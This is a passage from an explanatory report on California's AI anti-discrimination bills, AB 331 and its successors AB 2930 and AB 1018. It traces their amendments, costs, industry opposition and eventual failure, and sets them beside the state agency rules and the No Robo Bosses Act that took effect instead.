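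Some bills advanced that day despite industry opposition. The same committee passed a bill requiring human drivers in self-driving trucks, which the autonomous vehicle industry opposed. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed and passed a bill on social media companies' liability for harm to children. Holden's committee also had a way to address the coalition's first complaint about AB 331, the right of individuals to sue. It passed a separate bill on digital equity after adding a statement that the bill created no new right of action.

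The California Apartment Association (2023) wrote that AB 331 had stalled "following opposition" from the association. The bill did stall after the association opposed it, but that does not show that the association caused the result, and an industry group has an interest in advertising its influence. The association also called the bill the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act, which was the name of Ed Chau's AB 13.

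The committee may also have stopped the bill because the California Privacy Protection Agency and the Civil Rights Department were already working on rules for automated decisions. Bloomberg Law observed that the bill's failure would probably let both agencies continue without worrying about conflicts with a new law, though that likely effect is not evidence of the committee's motive. The coalition had warned about conflicting requirements in April, but the Appropriations Committee's staff did not mention the agencies' rules in their analysis.

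### Two other AI bills

Two narrower bills on the suspense files that week offer a comparison.

| | AB 331 | SB 313 | AB 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use of AI it addressed | Businesses and public agencies | State agencies | State agencies |
| Main new work for the state | Receiving assessments and collecting fines | Running an Office of Artificial Intelligence | Compiling an inventory of high-risk systems |
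| Opposition | Broad business coalition | Business groups, according to Bloomberg Law | None known by July |
| Result on May 18 | Held | Held | Passed with amendments |

SB 313, by Democratic senator Bill Dodd, would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence in the state's Department of Technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 313 (Dodd)* (2023), it would also have required state agencies to disclose when they were using generative AI to communicate with people, and to offer a human alternative. LegiScan's *CA SB313* shows that the bill passed its policy committee 11–0 on April 18, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it a month later.

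SB 313 failed even though it would not have exposed private companies to fines or lawsuits over their own use of AI, so an AI bill could be held without creating that risk. It would have required the state to set up and staff a new office during a deficit, which fits the budget explanation. The comparison is limited because a different committee, under a different chair, held SB 313.

AB 302, by the Democratic assemblymember Chris Ward, advanced from Holden's hearing. It required the Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies were using, developing or planning to buy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) explains that the list had to describe the decisions each system could make or support, the data it used, any research on how well it worked, any measures against errors and bias, and any process for contesting a decision.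 The department would report the results to the Legislature every year until 2029.

Such an inventory would have recorded software like Michigan's unemployment system, but AB 302 would not have required an agency to test the software, notify the people affected or stop using it. The committee narrowed the bill further by removing from its scope state boards and commissions that the Department of Consumer Affairs did not oversee. By July, AB 302 still had no known opponents, and another Senate committee had passed it 15–0. The bill required relatively little of the state and nothing of private business, so its success is consistent with both the budget and opposition explanations for AB 331's failure.

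### Bauer-Kahan and her critics afterward

Later in 2023, Bauer-Kahan told Capitol Weekly, a news outlet that covers California politics, that she wanted the law to have "teeth", but that how to achieve this had been "open to negotiation" and still was. She had a reason to sound flexible, since everyone involved expected her to try again, but her comments suggest that she saw enforcement as a main point to bargain over.

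Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that had signed the coalition's letter, told the outlet that she loved the bill's purpose but objected to private lawsuits, which she thought would let people make a living from suing while consumers paid the cost. She would accept enforcement by a public authority such as the Attorney General. Responding to this kind of argument, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that a bill without strong enforcement is "just a lot of pretty words" and that industry opposition often strips the right to sue from bills.

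Removing the right to sue might have won over some opponents, but it would not have reduced the Civil Rights Department's cost estimate.

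## The bill's return as AB 2930 and AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024, two weeks after AB 331 formally died. When that bill failed too, she introduced AB 1018 on February 20, 2025. Both got further than AB 331, passing the Assembly and reaching the Senate floor, but the Senate never voted on either. Bauer-Kahan kept the duty to notify people, dropped the individual right to sue, and added rights to correct wrong data and to appeal. She kept the impact assessment, AB 331's main requirement, until ten days before AB 1018 ran out of time.

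The table compares the last version of each bill.

| | AB 331 (April 2023) | AB 2930 (August 2024) | AB 1018 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eleven areas | Employment only | Employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance, government benefits |
| Who would receive assessments | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department | Nobody, since the bill no longer required any |
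| Notice and remedies | Advance notice; another process if the tool alone decided and an alternative was feasible | The same, plus correction of wrong data | Advance notice; explanation, correction and appeal after an adverse outcome |
| Who could sue | Individuals harmed by discrimination; public attorneys | Civil Rights Department | Attorney General |
| Public cost | $17 million to $20 million a year for the Civil Rights Department | The department's work on assessments and lawsuits | Hundreds of millions of dollars, by a 2025 estimate of a broader version |

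### AB 2930 and Workday

By 2024 Bauer-Kahan chaired the privacy committee that had first heard AB 331. Her new bill, AB 2930, began as a close copy, with the same yearly assessments, governance programs and exemption for most deployers with fewer than 25 employees. The main changes were to enforcement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), individuals could no longer sue, but public attorneys could, and a court could now impose a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation in cases of discrimination.

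Organizations would also have submitted their assessments to the Civil Rights Department only when it asked for them. This would probably have removed much of the paperwork behind the 2023 cost estimate, and AB 2930 passed the appropriations committees of both houses.

The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill even though it no longer included an individual right to sue. Microsoft supported it, as did Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees. Workday had helped shape the bill and had an interest in its details, because it would have been a developer under the bill and many of its customers would have been deployers. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy, which had backed AB 331 outright, would support AB 2930 only with amendments, as would TechEquity and SEIU California, the state branch of a large service workers' union.

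TechEquity's political arm, TechEquity Action, was a supporter by July, when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill. Workday moved in the opposite direction, from "endorse" to "support if amended". Bauer-Kahan's amendments may explain both moves, because they made the bill considerably stricter. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) describes it, the version of June 24 fixed several weaknesses in AB 331's text:

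- It replaced the undefined "controlling factor" with "substantial factor", meaning any element of the process capable of altering the outcome.
- It no longer required that anyone had developed and marketed a tool specifically for consequential decisions, so a manager who ranked résumés with a general-purpose chatbot could have been a deployer.
- It tied algorithmic discrimination to "unlawful" treatment under existing civil rights law, where AB 331 had said only "unjustified".
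- It required the notice to tell people how to request an alternative process, and gave them an explanation of the main factors behind a decision.
- It prohibited retaliation against people who used their rights under the bill.

The amended bill also barred deployers from using a tool, and developers from supplying one, if their assessment identified a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination that they had not yet mitigated. AB 331 had required organizations to describe such risks but had not specified what should happen next. The new rule gave organizations a reason not to look very hard for risks, because they wrote their own assessments and would lose the use of a tool by reporting a risk. The bill still did not require an outside auditor.

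Businesses got some concessions in return. The exemption for small deployers expanded to cover those with fewer than 55 employees. A deployer that used an unmodified tool as its developer intended could rely on the developer's assessment before first use. Assessments became exempt from the California Public Records Act, as the Chamber's coalition had asked in 2023. State agencies, whose compliance would have cost public money, could have had until 2031 to comply fully.

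In late August, Bauer-Kahan limited AB 2930 to employment, which excluded the landlords' screening services, hospital algorithms and benefits software that had illustrated the case for AB 331. The August 28 version, in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 2930*, also made the Civil Rights Department the only body that could sue. It required organizations to give the department any assessments they performed, apparently even if it had not requested them.

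Bauer-Kahan then pulled the bill rather than take the narrower version to a vote. On August 31, 2024, Senator Thomas Umberg had it moved to the inactive file, where the Senate keeps bills it is not ready to vote on. August 31 was the last day of the two-year session, so the Senate could not take the bill up again.

### AB 1018 in 2025

Bauer-Kahan had sponsored the two earlier bills herself, but SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018. Both groups had asked for changes to AB 2930 the year before.

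The new bill again covered a wide range of decisions and regulated more of how organizations make them. It applied to any *automated decision system* used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision, so a system whose score only helped a person decide could count. It let people correct the personal information a system had used and appeal the outcome. It also provided for third-party audits, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* called "substantial but controversial" and absent from the earlier bills.

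Developers would have done most of the testing and passed the results to deployers. This divided the work more clearly than AB 331, which had required two overlapping assessments. Deployers would have had to submit their systems to the audits. No agency would have received routine filings, but the Attorney General could have demanded an unredacted copy of an evaluation within 30 days. The Attorney General, local public prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and, in employment matters, the Labor Commissioner could have enforced the bill.

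The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50–16 on June 2, 2025, with 13 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11–2 on July 15. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the two votes against as Roger Niello and Suzette Valladares, both Republicans. Bauer-Kahan was already trimming the bill by then. The July 17 version dropped a right to opt out of the use of a system but kept the appeal provision.

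The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that AB 1018 would cost the public hundreds of millions of dollars, which surprised Bauer-Kahan. The estimate was far higher than the one for AB 331, but the two probably measure different things, since the earlier one left out what state and local agencies would spend to comply. AB 1018 also applied to those agencies, and their staff would have had to spend time on appeals for as long as the agencies used the systems.

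The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, was among the public bodies that objected. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council told senators that it shared the bill's goal of keeping people responsible for decisions but opposed the bill unless Bauer-Kahan amended it.

The Chamber also made cost the theme of its campaign, though it mostly meant the cost to business. Its August 13 letter to the committee, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), labeled the bill a "cost driver" and argued that a bill supposedly about high-risk systems reached businesses of every size and systems that posed much less risk.

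The committee passed the bill off its suspense file by 5–2 on August 29, despite a cost estimate far larger than the one for AB 331, which a different committee had considered in 2023. Bauer-Kahan amended the bill again on September 5, renaming the developers' performance evaluations "impact assessments" and letting developers give deployers a high-level summary instead of the results.

A week later, on September 12, she announced that she was holding the bill until 2026. CalMatters reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. AB 331 had faced 19 opponents at its first hearing. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) credited industry's concerns with helping to stop the bill.

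AB 1018 went to the inactive file on September 13 at Senator Scott Wiener's request. Unlike AB 2930, it still had a year left in the legislative session. In the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Bauer-Kahan described the pause as "not a retreat" and pointed to strong support in both houses, though the Senate had voted on the bill only in committee.

### The last ten days of AB 1018

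The bill stayed on the inactive file until August 21, 2026, when Bauer-Kahan revived it without the impact assessments and audits. Developers would only have had to keep records and give deployers instructions and technical information. Only people who had suffered an *adverse outcome*, such as a denial or materially worse terms, would still have had the right to an explanation, a correction or an appeal.

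The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) called the amendments "meaningful improvements," but the council remained opposed because businesses would still face new state rules and the risk of lawsuits.

The Chamber was not satisfied either. Its *Floor Alert* (2026) said its top concern was still that the bill covered tools that merely assist people, not just those that replace them. The Chamber also wanted to remove the notices and the rights to correct and appeal, which by then made up most of what was left of the bill. Its other requests included a ban on local rules, enforcement by the Attorney General alone, and 60 days to cure a violation. The alert called Colorado's experience "a warning, not a roadmap", but also cited the state as a model for enforcement. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then replaced it.

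On August 28 Bauer-Kahan granted the two requests about enforcement. Under the final text, given in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1018*, only the Attorney General could sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. If the Attorney General thought a violation could be fixed, the business would have 60 days to fix it before being sued. Knowing violators and repeat offenders could lose that chance, and the provision allowing it would have expired in 2030. The final text did not require the sworn promise of no further violations that had troubled business in 2023.

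The final text also addressed some earlier complaints. It added an exception for medical emergencies, which AB 331 lacked, and excluded calculators, spreadsheets and plain databases. A deployer could give the advance notice through a general statement on its website.

Under the final AB 1018, the landlord with 12 employees would no longer have needed an impact assessment or a governance program, but would have had to send each rejected applicant a written account of the decision and the screening service's role in it within 30 days. The applicant could then have asked which personal characteristics the service measured, where the data came from, and whether a person had reviewed the result. This would have given applicants a way to find out if the service had confused them with someone who had been evicted. But the landlord would not have had to offer a correction or an appeal, because those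 requirements applied only to deployers with more than 25 employees.

These rights would have addressed tools that are wrong about people of every group, a problem AB 331 mostly left alone. But the final text made a large exception for any system whose sole purpose was to detect or respond to suspected fraud, which would apparently have excluded software like Michigan's unemployment system.

The August 28 amendments also left little time to pass the bill. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the Senate could not vote until August 31, the last day of the session. The Assembly would then have had to agree to the Senate's changes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) lists no action on AB 1018 for that day or the next, which suggests that the Senate never took it up. The California Hospital Association's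 *Bill Tracker* confirms that the bill missed the deadline and is dead, so, as in 2023, opponents did not have to go on record with a vote against it.

### What took effect by other routes

While the bills were failing, the two state agencies finished the rules they had been writing in 2023. Each set does part of what AB 331 was meant to do.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted its rules in July 2025, after weakening earlier drafts. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the requirements for that technology. They must then tell people before using the technology on them, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out. A business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. The opt-out also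 has exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work assignment decisions.

These rights are stronger than those in AB 331, which did not provide for an explanation or an appeal, but they apply to far fewer decisions. An early draft covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is close to the limit the Chamber wanted in AB 1018. If an employee understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The decisions must also concern finance, housing, education, employment or health care, which leaves out areas such as criminal justice, voting and utilities.

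The privacy rules also require a risk assessment, which is the closest requirement California has adopted to AB 331's impact assessment. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect, and must start sending the agency summary information by April 1, 2028. They must weigh the benefits of each use against its risks to privacy. The rules list discrimination among the harms a business may consider, whereas AB 331 would have required businesses to analyze it.

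The rules are based on the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to for-profit businesses that are fairly large or deal heavily in personal data. They do not cover public agencies and most likely do not cover a landlord with 12 employees. Individuals cannot sue over violations.

The Civil Rights Council's rules took effect on October 1, 2025, and come closer to AB 331's ban on discrimination. They confirm that an employer violates the Fair Employment and Housing Act if it uses an automated decision system that discriminates based on a characteristic the act protects. The rules also cover systems that only facilitate a human decision, and they generally apply to employers with five or more employees. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

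The council's rules give employers a reason to test their systems for bias, though they do not require it. When a worker or applicant brings a claim, evidence of such testing or the lack of it is relevant, as are the quality of the testing, how recent it was and what the employer did about the results. Juan Soto, the applicant in the Judiciary Committee's example, could therefore sue an employer whose portal had screened him out and point to the employer's failure to check the tool. But he would first have to suspect the tool, and the rules do not require the employer to tell him about it. They also impose no general duty on developers to assess what they sell, and do not apply to lending, health care or government benefits.

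In 2026 the Legislature passed a narrower measure, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, by Democratic senator Jerry McNerney. Newsom had signed it by October 2, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026). The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the worker's data used in the decision.

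Newsom also signed AB 1883, on workplace surveillance tools. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counts AB 1883 and SB 947 among the year's victories for digital rights. SB 947 gives workers a human check that AB 331 did not guarantee, but its rules apply to discipline and firing, so they would not cover a hiring tool like the one Amazon abandoned.
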